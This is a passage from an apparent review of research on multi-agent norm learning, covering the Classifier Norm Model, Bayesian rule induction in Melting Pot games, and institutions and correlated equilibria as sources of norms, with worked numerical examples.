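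Vinitsky and colleagues call this difference a "teaching signal" because a reinforcement learner can learn from it that working reduces punishment. With the classifier, the signal against free riding was clear early in training in the berry game, but it was noisier and appeared later in Clean Up. A second signal, against switching from the dominant colour to the next most common one, was even stronger. This suggests the norm did more to keep agents working on the same thing than to make them work.

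A bandwagon effect would produce this result. An agent that plants the second colour stands out, and any early tendency to punish it gives every classifier the same cue. But agents that prefer red have their own reason to stop others planting green, so some of this punishment could come from rivalry between the two camps. Ordinary learners have the same tastes but produced a weaker signal, which suggests that rivalry doesn't explain all of it.

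### Chance, and a possible tilt

The results fit the bandwagon account of Vinitsky and colleagues, in which the CNM magnifies patterns that arise by chance early in training. Different groups ended up at different corners, and most of the movement happened early. But no experiment changed the early pattern to see whether the outcome would change too. One could test this by adding false punishments of green planters to the record at the start of training and checking whether more groups than usual settled on red.

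Chance explains the choice of colour better than it explains the norm against free riding. If free riding and planting were equally likely targets at first, we would expect some groups to develop a strong norm against planting. In the combined results, however, the classifier made agents less likely to free ride on average.

Competition for food may have influenced the outcome, since shots at rivals are also recorded as disapproval. The targets are often agents that have just eaten, and in an even mix two thirds of the planters that eat a berry turn grey. Grey agents would then receive disproportionately many hits even if nobody minded free riding. The classifier would label them as disapproved, the pseudoreward would encourage more shots at them, and competition would thereby produce a norm against eating without planting.

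This explanation is a conjecture. If it is right, the agents could have learned the useful norm without recognizing that free riding is harmful, but their success would depend on how the game colours its players. One could test this by adding a separate beam for competition, keeping its shots out of the record, and checking whether the norm still forms. *NormGym* avoids the ambiguity by giving sanctions their own signal, a red X that appears on the target for one step.

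### Berries that nobody prefers

Some CNM groups settled on blue. Every agent would have earned at least as much if the group had chosen red or green, and half would have earned twice as much. But once most patches are blue and agents punish those who plant anything else, no agent gains by switching alone, because it would be punished and its few red berries would ripen slowly.

An all-blue group still eats three times as many berries as an evenly mixed one, so the blue norm is inferior but not harmful. It also treats everyone alike. In an all-red group, agents that prefer green do the same work for half the points and are likely to be punished if they plant green. Blue is the only single colour that avoids this inequality. Nothing in the agents' design makes them value equality, and they presumably settled on blue by accident.

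Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in some games the CNM might produce only harmful or deeply unfair norms, and they don't fully explain how it selects among outcomes. They regard its ability to produce bad norms as an advantage for modelling human societies, where such norms are common. It is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to deploy these agents, because the group gets no signal that a better norm exists. They also warn that maintaining any norm takes effort, which may sometimes exceed the benefit.

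### Changing parts of the design

Vinitsky and colleagues then altered the CNM in three ways and ran each variant ten times. They used only Clean Up, which has fewer agents and is faster to train on. A run of the berry game took 16 graphics processors two days.

| Change | Effect on the group's total reward |
|---|---|
| The classifier never stops learning | Rises steeply early on, then falls quickly |
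| Each agent learns only from sanctions it has experienced | Higher than ordinary learners, lower than with public sanctions |
| Both pseudorewards are 0.9 | Slightly lower than the standard CNM, still higher than ordinary learners |

The early rise in the first variant shows that a classifier can help while it is still learning, but the agents couldn't sustain the benefit. Counting hits by the target's colour would help to separate the two suggested causes of the decline. Forgetting should reduce punishment of grey agents, while learning from stray shots at workers should increase punishment of coloured ones.

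The decline also poses a problem for a later conjecture. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* proposes that established norms reinforce themselves, because each sanction adds to the weight of precedent and makes onlookers more likely to comply and to enforce. But in Clean Up, the agents that kept learning from new sanctions lost what they had gained. When people obey a norm, there are few new sanctions to serve as precedents, so self-reinforcement may need a long memory or people who talk about old offences. The CNM has neither, and freezing the classifier substitutes for them.

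The second variant most directly tests the value of public sanctions. Agents no longer learned from the whole group's record. When an agent was punished, it still received the image its punisher had seen, as if it could imagine itself in the punisher's position. The paper also describes these events as ones the agent directly observed, which could include more than its own punishments. Agents still did better than ordinary learners, so a public record is helpful but not essential.

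Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that private learning works less well because each classifier has fewer examples, and so learns a noisier norm more slowly. Another possibility is that the classifiers disagree, since private experience may teach one agent to punish cleaners of the first pollutant and another to punish cleaners of the second. Giving every agent the same small sample of the public record could distinguish these explanations. If the small sample worked as well as the full record, agreement would matter more than the amount of data.

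The gap would probably be larger in the berry game. When hits fall evenly on sixteen agents, each agent receives only a sixteenth of them, which is a smaller share of the evidence than it would have in a smaller group. The two camps also start with different tastes, so agents need a common record more to settle their disagreement.

In the third variant, shooting an approved rival to get an apple brings a small gain instead of a loss, because the penalty of 0.9 is less than the apple's 1 point. The group's reward fell only slightly, which is reassuring because a designer would rarely know the right values in advance. But the variant changed both the size of the pseudorewards and the ratio between them, so it doesn't show which mattered. No variant removed the reward for punishing while keeping the penalty for mistaken punishment, which would have shown whether the CNM helps mainly by encouraging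 useful sanctions or by discouraging mistaken ones.

### Later uses and challenges

Researchers have since used the games and studied the problem more than they have used the CNM itself. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) combines parts of Clean Up with other Melting Pot games, but its agents infer explicit rules instead of training a classifier on images.

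*Melting Pot 2.0* includes a scenario that would be a good test of the CNM. Four agents that prefer red join twelve that already plant green, and the newcomers do best by planting green too. In another scenario, two visitors join fourteen residents, who should punish the visitors if they plant the wrong colour. Vinitsky and colleagues trained all their agents together from the start, so they didn't find out whether a CNM agent can join an established group. A CNM agent with a frozen classifier might begin by punishing the residents for planting green.

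Leibo and colleagues' theory poses a more basic challenge because it treats a sanction as information. On this view, the 10-point loss isn't essential, and a harmless public rebuke could still change how everyone behaves. But CNM agents comply mainly because they lose points and time when punished. An experiment with harmless zaps would show how much they still follow the norm without that threat.

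Game theorists would ask whether the agents' behaviour is stable under the rewards of the game itself. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) cites the CNM as experimental work that a theory of norms should connect with, but doesn't analyse it. In Puelma Touzel's account, a norm specifies what each agent should do and what to expect of others, often in response to a signal. For example, drivers at a crossroads follow traffic lights because each does best by obeying their own signal while the others obey theirs. This is called a *correlated equilibrium*.

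The theory also shows how temptation limits what a signal can achieve. Suppose two drivers can each stop or go. If both go, they crash and get 0, and a driver who stops while the other goes gets 1. If both stop, each gets a reward larger than 1, but a driver who goes while the other stops gets *L* more than that. If the lights never show green to both drivers, obeying a red light is worthwhile only if both see red at most 1/(1 + 2*L*) of the time. This limit is a half when *L* is 0.5 and a fifth when *L* is 2.

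Punishment can raise this limit by making disobedience less tempting. But CNM agents may keep planting only because of the pseudoreward. An agent that cared only about berries might stop punishing, and others could then return to free riding. Vinitsky and colleagues could have checked this by setting the pseudoreward to zero late in training and letting the agents continue to learn.

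## 2024: Inferring shared rules from compliance and violations

The CNM needs examples of punishment, so it can learn little from a group whose members already obey. A newcomer to such a group can still learn from how its members behave. If the new driver sees car after car wait for a green light at an empty crossroads at night, she will suspect a rule, because each driver would get home sooner by going through.

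*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) presents an agent that infers which rules best explain other agents' behavior. It assumes that most of them follow one shared set of rules while each pursues its own interests. Behavior that would be odd for a purely self-interested agent is the most informative.

An earlier paper, *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020), argues that learning norms from signs of violation is difficult, perhaps impossible, when agents mostly comply, and proposes watching compliant agents instead. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues use both compliance and violations in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (2016). Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents also use both, and they act on the norms they have inferred while still learning.

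### Adding rules to a Markov game

The setting is a *norm-augmented Markov game*, which adds three things to an ordinary Markov game:

- *Possible norms*: each norm ν is a function that takes an agent's history of states and actions and returns 0 if the agent has complied and 1 if it has violated the norm.
- *Beliefs*: each agent starts with a probability, for every possible norm, that the agents as a whole comply with it at least 1 − ε of the time, where ε is a tolerated rate of violation.
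- *Violation costs*: each agent suffers an internal loss, C(ν), when it breaks a norm that it believes in.

If the agent treats the norms as independent, its reward becomes

R′ = R − Σ P(ν) C(ν) ν(h)

where R is the ordinary reward, h is the agent's history and P(ν) is its current belief in the norm. Suppose an apple is worth 1 point and taking it would break a norm with a violation cost of 2. The agent gains by taking the apple until its belief in the norm passes 50%.

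Norms are either *prohibitions* or *obligations*. A prohibition specifies an action and a forbidden result, such as moving onto a cell that holds an apple and lies in another agent's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, an agent in the cleaner's role must clean the river within 20 steps once more than 30% of it is polluted.

Agents plan using a model of how the world responds to their actions. Normally they look for the most rewarding actions that break no prohibition. When something triggers an obligation, they switch to reaching its goal, and if several are waiting, they take them in order. They don't anticipate obligations, so a cleaner will leave for a distant orchard just before the river reaches 30%.

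### From conduct to belief

After each step, the agent updates its belief in a set of norms N with Bayes' rule:

P(N | actions) ∝ P(actions | N) × P(N)

The first term on the right is the probability that the others would have acted as they did if they all knew N and planned accordingly. The second is the agent's belief in N before seeing those actions.

For a single rule, the calculation is easiest in odds. Suppose the new driver thinks there is a 5% chance of a rule against driving through red lights at night, which is odds of 1 to 19. She thinks drivers would wait 95% of the time if the rule existed and 50% of the time if it didn't. A driver is 1.9 times as likely to wait if the rule exists (0.95/0.5), so each driver she sees wait multiplies the odds by 1.9. A driver is a tenth as likely to go through if the rule exists (0.05/0.5), so each driver she sees go through divides them by 10.

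| What she has seen | Belief in the rule |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Five drivers wait | 57% |
| Five wait, one goes through | 12% |
| Ten wait | 97% |
| Ten wait, one goes through | 76% |

One violation cancels out between three and four compliant acts. If more than about 22% of drivers went through, her belief in the rule would tend to fall towards zero, even if drivers still waited far more often than she would expect without a rule. She assumes that people who know a rule nearly always follow it, so she has trouble recognizing one that they often break.

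In the experiments, the agent derives these ratios by planning. It calculates Q(*s*, *a*), the long-run value of taking action *a* in state *s*, both with and without the rule, and assumes that other agents choose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q). For example, an agent might choose between a neighbour's apple, worth 1, and an empty cell. With the violation cost of 1 that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use, and ignoring later consequences, it would take the apple 73% of the time without the rule and 50% with it. Leaving the apple is therefore about 1.9 times as likely with the rule as without it. If the forbidden cell held nothing of value, this ratio would be only about 1.5, because the agent would give up nothing by avoiding the cell.

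This reasoning depends on knowing what others want, since an agent that disliked apples would behave just like one that respected property. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) addresses a version of this problem. It sorts demonstrators into groups with similar preferences, and infers that a state is off limits only if assuming so makes every group's behaviour more probable.

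### One rule at a time

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan wrote a list of 68 possible rules. Any combination could be in force, which gives about 300 billion billion possible sets of rules. That is too many to compare, so they use a *mean-field approximation*, which keeps a separate probability for each rule and updates it as though no other rule existed.

This makes the problem manageable, but the same evidence can now count fully toward two rules. Suppose agents never enter each other's orchards. Either a ban on taking apples from another's territory or a ban on entering it would explain this. If each rule starts at 5% probability and each observation is 1.9 times likelier under either or both rules than under neither, ten observations raise both probabilities to 97%. An exact calculation would leave each at about 51%, because once one rule explains the conduct, there is little reason to believe in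 the other.

An agent must also decide how to act on rules it is unsure about. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan try two methods. With a *threshold*, the agent obeys every rule whose probability is at least 95% and ignores the rest. With *sampling*, it draws a set of rules at random according to their probabilities, obeys that set for 10 or 15 steps, and draws again. A sampling agent that gives each of the 68 rules a 5% chance will obey an average of 3.4 of them at a time. Agents behave more steadily with the threshold, while sampling leads them to try out rules that may not exist.

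### A newcomer among experienced agents

The experiments take place in a world built from several Melting Pot games. Apples regrow faster when other apples are near, and more slowly as the river gets dirty. Each agent has a marked territory and an appearance that shows whether it is a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran each condition 13 times.

In the first experiment, one newcomer joined three experienced agents for 300 steps. The experienced agents were certain of five norms (two prohibitions and three obligations), while the newcomer started with a 5% belief in every rule on the list. It came to believe most of the five. The exception was the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples, where its belief averaged only 40%. The farmer had to chase the cleaner around the map to pay and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that the duty didn't exist.

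It also inferred many rules that nobody was following. The next table counts a rule as learned when its probability reaches 95%. Recall is the share of the five real norms that the newcomer learned, and precision is the share of its learned rules that were real. The last two columns are rough estimates from these averages.

| Step | Recall | Precision | Real norms learned | False rules learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
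| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 4.2 | 8.8 |

More observation made the newcomer less accurate overall, because it learned false rules faster than real ones. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, final precision was 0.06, which again implies about nine false rules. The errors therefore seem to come mostly from the learning method and the environment, and to depend little on the number of real norms.

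Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan identify two causes. The mean-field approximation can't resolve the overlap between rules, and the newcomer mistook regularities of the world for norms. For instance, because regular cleaning kept the river from getting more than 55% polluted, the newcomer learned that nobody may move while pollution is above that level.

A newcomer that obeys false rules is probably less dangerous than one that ignores real ones, but it can still do harm. An agent that stands still whenever the river is filthy can't help clean it. False rules could also spread if others took the newcomer's behavior as evidence, much as some women on Yasawa seem to have extended the moray taboo to freshwater eels.

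A second comparison tested how the norms affected the group. When the experienced agents followed all five, the group's total reward kept rising and few apple fields dried up, whereas the fields dried up quickly when they followed none. The duty to clean the river seems to have helped most. Bans on picking apples where few were left had little effect, perhaps because the agents couldn't eat the apples they saved. These results are good evidence that the norms suit this world, but weaker evidence that learning them helps, because the three experienced agents followed the norms whatever the newcomer did. The right comparison for measuring the benefit of learning would have been a group whose fourth member never learned the norms.

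### When the experts die

The second main experiment tests whether norms can outlast the agents who first held them. Six agents share the world, two in each role, and three of them know the norms at the start. Each agent lives for a fixed number of steps. When it dies, a newborn takes over its role, starting with a 5% belief in every rule. Deaths are staggered, so newborns always have older agents to watch.

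The ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Every agent was subject to it, so a newborn could learn it from all five others. But the group forgot all the obligations it had started with, and a lifespan of 600 steps, twice the length of the first experiment, wasn't enough to pass them on reliably.

Obligations apply to particular roles, so a newborn cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suspect that the sampling also contributed. Agents resampled their rules every 10 steps, and an agent halfway through a job would abandon it if the new sample left out the duty. If a job spans two samples, an agent that is 70% confident in the duty finishes the job only about half the time.

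The learning rule probably made this worse. Each agent assumes that the others know the norms with certainty, so it can't attribute an abandoned job to the cleaner's uncertainty. It counts the lapse as evidence against the duty, becomes less confident that the duty exists, and cleans less often. This assumption speeds up learning when the others are experts, as in the first experiment, but it can mislead agents when most of the others are still learning. Testing the obligations again with a threshold, or with draws that last until the job is finished, would show how much of the forgetting was due to sampling.

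### Agreement without a starting norm

In the last experiment, three agents, one in each role, start with no established norms. Each gives every rule the same low probability and samples which rules to obey. If one agent happens to draw a rule against entering other territories, the others see it keep out and become slightly more likely to draw that rule themselves. When they do, they provide more evidence for it. This is a bandwagon effect like the CNM's, but driven by imitation of conduct instead of punishment.

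Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan track agreement by comparing two averages of the agents' beliefs. If two agents are 95% sure of a rule and the third is 5% sure, the ordinary average is 65%, but the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) is only 36%. The ordinary average rose gradually, and the geometric mean rose sharply later, so a rule typically gained some believers before everyone accepted it.

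The graph covers only the five leading rules that ended above 95%, so it doesn't show how often rules succeed. The experiment also doesn't test whether groups can settle a real disagreement. The agents begin with identical beliefs and diverge only by chance, although the paper describes groups that converge from divergent beliefs. A harder test would put agents that are already confident of opposite rules in the same world.

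Many of the rules that emerged were silly. In apparently 6 of the 13 runs, the agents came to believe that nobody may move while facing east. Others were useful, such as a duty for egalitarians to clean the river, which emerged in about 8 runs. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute the silly rules to the violation cost, which makes agents obey any rule they believe in, whether or not it is useful. They suggest that agents would arrive at better norms if they chose more strategically which ones to follow.

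A different simulation kept such rules out more successfully. In *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024), agents that inferred norms in a medical setting came to believe most strongly in the core clinical protocols, such as which diagnostic tests doctors must use. Unlike the three agents in the apple world, though, they had some external regulation to guide them.

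### The missing sanctions

None of these experiments includes sanctions, so the newcomer is never punished for taking an apple and never sees anyone else punished. Agents comply because their designers gave them a violation cost, just as the designers of the CNM gave it a reward for punishing. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan argue that machines need less external motivation because designers can often build in a motivation to comply. They accept that sanctions matter where designers can't control agents' motivations, which would include the self-driving cars of competing companies.

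If a norm is a classification backed by sanctions, these agents learn which patterns of behavior look like rules, which is slightly different from learning norms. A habit that everyone shares but nobody would enforce can also look like a rule. This may also help explain the low precision, because the newcomer can't discover that the group wouldn't mind if someone moved while the river was dirty.

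Sanctions would fit into the same calculation. Suppose the new driver has seen five cars wait, so she is 57% confident that the rule exists, and then a car goes through the red light. She thinks other drivers honk at 60% of cars that go through if the rule exists, and at 3% if it doesn't.

| What happens next | Belief in the rule |
|---|---|
| She can't tell whether anyone honks | 12% |
| Somebody honks | 72% |
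| Nobody honks | 5% |

If a violation is punished, she becomes more confident than she was before it happened, but if it goes unpunished, her confidence returns to its starting level. With these invented figures, she learns more from the response to the violation than from the violation itself.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that sanctions could be added as a built-in action such as the zapping beam, a learned habit such as taking a thief's apples, or a norm in their own right. The list of 68 rules already contains a duty to sanction anyone who violates a norm, although the experienced agents didn't follow it. An agent that inferred this duty from others' conduct would have a reason to enforce the group's norms without a separate reward for punishing. A sanction is usually both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to comply with it, and their framework could separate these two effects.

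### Three hundred steps against millions

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that their method needs orders of magnitude less experience than *model-free* norm learning from sanctions. A model-free learner adjusts its habits according to their results, without planning from a model of the world. The berry-game agents and the CNM both learn their behaviour this way. The newcomer among the apples learned most of its norms in 300 steps, while the CNM groups took up to 100 million steps to make most of the change in their planting. Taken at face value, that is a ratio of over 300,000.

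The numbers are right, but they come from different tasks. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan support the claim that model-free methods need millions of steps by citing the 2020 paper on conventions in which Köster and colleagues introduced Allelopathic Harvest. Its standard runs lasted 10 million steps, a length Köster and colleagues call arbitrary. Punishment played only a secondary part. The agents, like those of the CNM, had no existing norm to learn, and they spent some of those steps learning to see, move and eat.

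The Bayesian newcomer starts with most of this knowledge. It has a reasonably accurate model of the world, sees the full state and everyone's actions, and has a list of 68 possible rules that includes all the real ones. There are about 10 million ways to choose five rules from 68, so 24 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to identify the right five. The newcomer sees 900 actions by three agents who follow those rules with complete confidence. The CNM's classifier has no such list and has to find a pattern in images of 88 by 88 pixels.

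The method also needs less experience but more computation. For each possible rule, the agent has to work out how others would plan if that rule were in force, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that this makes the method slower to run. The tradeoff makes sense for a robot in a care home, where every mistake affects a resident, but not in a fast simulator, where the agent can gather experience quickly.

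*NormGym* offers a somewhat fairer test of model-free learning, because its newcomer enters a community with an established norm. The paper trained a deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement learner, from scratch on each of 50 norms for a million steps. Afterwards, it completed its task without a violation in 8% or 12.7% of tests on a familiar layout, depending on the type of network. It never succeeded on norms about how to move or queue. Without penalties for violations and collisions, one version completed the task every time, so the norms and the other agents caused its failures.

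This supports the view that learning norms by trial and error alone takes a great deal of experience, but it doesn't show how much of the Bayesian agent's advantage comes from inference and how much from prior knowledge. A direct comparison would place both kinds of learner in the same established community, give the sanction learner a trained policy and the same 68 rules, and count the steps until each reliably obeyed the norms. No such comparison appears to exist. For now, it is safer to conclude that an agent that already understands its world and knows roughly what the rules might be can learn them from a few hundred observations.

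### What each method can learn

The two methods fail in different places, largely because one assumes that most agents comply and the other needs some agents to punish.

| Situation | Bayesian rule learner | CNM |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone complies, so nobody punishes | Can infer the rule | Has no punished cases to learn from |
| Most agents break the rule, and others sometimes punish them | Tends to reject the rule | Can learn it if violators attract more punishment than others |
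| Agents must do something before a deadline | Can learn the obligation | Can't recognize a violation from one image |
| Agents share a habit that nobody enforces | May mistake it for a rule | Has no evidence of disapproval |
| The rule is missing from the list | Can't learn it | Can learn it if violators look different |

The second row describes a group that is only starting to enforce a norm, as when Vinitsky and colleagues' agents began to punish free riders while nearly everyone was still free riding. A learner relying on conduct alone would conclude that free riding was allowed. The first row describes the same group after the norm has succeeded. An agent using both kinds of evidence could in principle recognize the norm at both stages.

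The last row is the hardest for the Bayesian learner to overcome. As Köster and colleagues point out, no amount of evidence can raise a probability from zero, and a rule outside the list has a probability of zero. For example, the list contains no rule against picking two apples in a row, so in a group with that rule, the newcomer would learn nothing or settle on a listed rule that roughly fits.

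A longer list of candidate rules would help, but it would take more computation and include more rules that fit the observations by chance. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a large language model could supply the candidates, since it can state rules in ordinary language and judge which are plausible. A separate method might have to do the inference, because in *NormGym* such models learned almost nothing from watching others comply.

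## 2024–2026: Deciding whose disapproval defines the norm

The Classifier Norm Model gives every punishment the same weight as evidence, regardless of who punished or why. Suppose the new driver stops to let someone cross, the van driver behind her honks, and a cyclist shouts at him for honking. She has seen two sanctions that can't both reflect the city's norm. The van driver may be impatient, may not have noticed the pedestrian, or may be right about how people drive there.

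When people see a punishment, they seem to judge the punisher and the act together. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) measured what observers conclude when an authority punishes someone. They argue that the same punishment can teach some observers the norm and undermine the authority's legitimacy with others. An artificial learner also needs a way to decide which sanctions to trust, and the simplest is to find someone whose judgment everyone else accepts.

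### Chieftains and altars

A *classification institution* is a body whose verdicts on right and wrong a group treats as authoritative, such as a court or Iceland's Law Speaker. *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) also counts a culture's unwritten sense of what is allowed as an implicit classification institution, and suggests that small bands of foragers relied on this kind alone. As groups grow and their members have less in common, disputes multiply, and people start to want an identifiable body to settle them.

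Such a body helps a newcomer only if the newcomer knows which one the group obeys. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) gave this problem to agents built on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The agent arrives in a village called Skymeadow and is told to be a good citizen. It can harvest five kinds of fruit, and it knows that the village does better when everyone harvests the same kind. At the start of each time step, one or more chieftains announce which fruit to harvest. The other villagers follow fixed policies that the researchers wrote, and their only sanction is to criticize anyone who picks the wrong fruit.

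For each action the agent is considering, the *normative module* uses the language model to predict whether the villagers would criticize it and whether each chieftain would. The weighted majority algorithm, a learning method from the 1990s, then gives more weight to chieftains whose predicted judgments match the villagers'.

In a common version of the algorithm, each chieftain starts with a weight of 1 and loses half of it whenever he disagrees with the villagers. The agent predicts criticism by a weighted vote. Suppose there are four chieftains, and the villagers always agree with one of them. Whenever the vote is wrong, chieftains with at least half the total weight were wrong. Their weights are halved, so the total falls by at least a quarter. It starts at 4 and can't fall below 1, the weight of the chieftain who is always right, so the agent makes at most four mistakes. With a hundred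 chieftains it would make at most sixteen. The guarantee holds if the agent finds out what the villagers disapprove of. In Skymeadow the agent relies on the language model's prediction of this, and a wrong prediction would increase the wrong chieftain's influence.

The first experiment has a single chieftain, whom nobody obeys. She asks for apples, but the villagers all pick another fruit and criticize anyone who picks apples. With five villagers, the agent with the module had almost stopped picking apples by the time its behaviour settled, which took four to eight time steps. With one villager, it still picked apples, and picked more of them when there were more kinds of fruit. This is reasonable, because when the one villager and the chieftain disagree, there is no majority to follow. An agent without the module kept picking many apples even when everyone else avoided them and criticized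 it.

The second experiment had several chieftains, but the villagers all obeyed the same one, who asked for apples. The agent with the module picked apples at least 90% of the time in every version. The agent without it often failed to settle on apples, especially when there were few villagers to object.

The module clearly helped, although each condition ran only three times. It is less clear what the agent learned, since it could have reached 90% by noticing that its neighbours pick apples and complain about people who don't, without working out whose orders they were following. Knowing the authority is most useful when the order changes, because the agent can then switch at once instead of waiting to see whom the villagers criticize. Sarkar and colleagues could have tested this by having the chieftain ask for plums halfway through. They also describe the outcome as better for the group's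 welfare, but they only tell the agents that a single crop is best and don't model the benefit.

A sample conversation from the first experiment shows that the words of a sanction can mislead. The agents warn each other against rushing to pick apples, because the elders taught them to diversify the harvest, but then all four pick bananas. A newcomer who took the criticism literally would pick a different fruit from everyone else and soon draw complaints.

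*Altared Environments*, a preliminary paper from the same year, tests a similar idea on reinforcement learners in a version of Allelopathic Harvest. An altar in the middle of the map displays the approved colour, red, and an agent that steps on the altar keeps the image in memory. An agent gains 10 points for hitting an agent of any other colour and loses 10 for hitting a red one. The target loses 10 either way. A second population has the same rewards but no altar. In a third, an agent neither gains nor loses points for hitting another.

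The third population never settled on a colour. The other two both reached more than 95% red, but the agents with the altar earned more, even without counting the points for punishing. They also punished offenders more often as training went on. Agents without the altar largely stopped punishing, and several were still free riding or planting other colours.

The altar always displayed red, so it contained nothing the agents couldn't learn from the rewards alone, and it isn't obvious why it helped. A better test, as in Skymeadow, would be to change the message and see whether the agents' behavior changed with it.

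### Institutions for AI agents

Hadfield and colleagues want to build classification institutions for AI agents that do business in the real world. In one of their examples, an agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer. A local official urges the retailer to drop a supplier, perhaps because the supplier treats its workers unfairly or because it opposed the official's re-election. A lower court or a crowd on social media might accuse another supplier of not paying its taxes. An agent that only counted expressions of disapproval would give the crowd more weight than the court.

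Their main proposal is a *Model Specification Institution*, in which citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write and update a document describing what a community expects of AI agents. Democratic procedures, not AI companies, would select the members. The institution would also publish examples for training and answer agents' questions as they arise, by asking a human jury or predicting what the jury would decide. A retailers' association might set one up to stop its members' agents from giving in to political pressure. Reputation networks, like the ratings on shopping sites, would help agents avoid partners that break the rules.

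Agents would also need *normative competence*, the ability to detect sanctions, work out what they were for and adjust their behavior. Hadfield and colleagues define it by comparing a newcomer with an agent that already knows what the group disapproves of and how it punishes. A newcomer is competent to within ε if, averaged over the groups it might join, its expected return is at most ε lower than the informed agent's. They point out that ε can't be very small if the only way to learn a rule is to break it. For example, a newcomer that learns four rules this way and loses 5 points for each sanction ends up 20 points behind.

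They treat compliance separately, because an agent could avoid punishment by breaking rules only where nobody is looking. They measure it with *sanction regret*, which counts how many more punishable acts, punished or not, an agent commits than it would if it followed the group's established pattern. The inspiration is Adam Smith, who distinguished avoiding blame from avoiding conduct that deserves it.

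This is a research agenda without experiments, and it doesn't fully resolve the original difficulty. An institution has authority only as long as people act on its verdicts. The agenda follows Hadfield and Weingast's model, in which people are expected to support an institution that is stable, clear and neutral. An agent would still have to check that they do by watching whom people punish.

### Sanctions as precedents

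The theory of appropriateness that Leibo and colleagues propose does not require a formal institution. It starts from *conventions*, patterns of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. A pattern counts as a convention if replacing someone's memories of people doing one thing with memories of them doing another would make her more likely to do the second. A norm exists when people sanction a behaviour according to a convention that holds widely among strangers, not just within a family or a circle of friends.

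What counts as a sanction also depends on convention. People nearly everywhere may recognize ostracism, but a hand gesture is an insult only where people take it as one. A newcomer therefore has to learn both which acts express disapproval and which behavior provokes it. Vinitsky and colleagues spared their agents the first task by specifying which acts were sanctions.

Sanctions are usually about a role, such as pedestrian or senator, more than a particular person, so bystanders who might one day be in that role can learn from them. Each sanction is also a precedent for further sanctioning.

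Because a norm requires a widespread convention, a learner has a reason to discount one person's grudges. If the van driver honks at everyone who stops for pedestrians but no other driver does, his honking is a personal habit, not evidence of a norm. But the formal definition of a sanction is very broad, covering any socially caused information that makes someone prefer an action she would not otherwise have chosen. In one of the paper's examples, Alice would eat an apple, but she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, so she eats a banana instead. Bob's request fits the definition even though he disapproves of nothing, and a mugger's threat would fit it too.

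To separate norms from requests and threats, a learner must therefore tell whether the pattern is a convention among strangers. Leibo and colleagues say only that a "large enough fraction" of people must classify behaviour in compatible ways. They also cite experiments in which a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority passed about 25% of the group, so a learner that followed the majority could adopt a norm just as the group was abandoning it.

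They also distinguish *explicit norms*, which people can state as rules, from *implicit norms*, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. In an agent built on a language model, explicit norms are text in the agent's memory, and implicit norms are part of the network's weights. They expect the implicit norm to prevail when the two conflict, because repetition can change it but argument can't. A newcomer might then know that a village disapproves of picking apples and still pick them out of habit. In Skymeadow, the agent without the module behaved somewhat like this, though the experiment doesn't show why.

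### Norms as shared signals

In Puelma Touzel's account, which simplifies a 2019 theory by Bryce Morsky and Erol Akçay, a norm can work without any sanctions. It only has to be a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal assigns each player an action and nobody gains by ignoring it while the others follow it. In the earlier example of two drivers at a crossroads, suppose each gets 3 if both stop, and one who goes while the other stops gets 3.5. Stopping while the other goes still earns 1, and a crash earns 0. Without traffic lights, in one equilibrium each driver stops at random two-thirds of the time. Each then earns 2.33 on average, and they crash at one meeting in nine.

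With lights that are never green for both drivers, a driver who sees green does better by going (3.5 against 3), because the other will stop. If she sees red, her best choice depends on how likely the other is to see red too.

| How often both see red | Chance that the other also sees red | Payoff from stopping on red | Payoff from going on red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 57% | 2.14 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 67% | 2.33 | 2.33 |
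| 60% | 75% | 2.50 | 2.63 |

Obeying stops being rational above 50%. At that limit, each driver earns 2.63 on average, about an eighth more than without lights, and nobody crashes. The advantage is greater when the payoff for going while the other stops is higher. If that payoff is 5 instead of 3.5, drivers can earn about 1.8 times as much with lights as without, the largest advantage in the analysis.

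Puelma Touzel then models a population in which norms that earn more than average spread. When both drivers often see red, almost every starting mixture ends with everyone obeying the lights. When they rarely both see red, the opposite norm, to stop on green and go on red, can also take over, because the lights nearly always show the two drivers different colours and it hardly matters which colour means go. So a newcomer who learns that everybody watches the lights still has to learn what each colour means. The signal doesn't have to come from an institution, since players could use what others did in the previous round.

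Sarkar and colleagues apply the same concept to punishment. In their formal model, players choose what to do and whom to punish, and the chieftain's announcement signals whom to punish. The announcement selects one of the many rules that punishment could sustain. If everyone else punishes people who ignore the call for apples, a villager gains nothing by punishing according to a rule of his own. Sarkar and colleagues largely leave open why he would punish anyone at all.

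### False accusations

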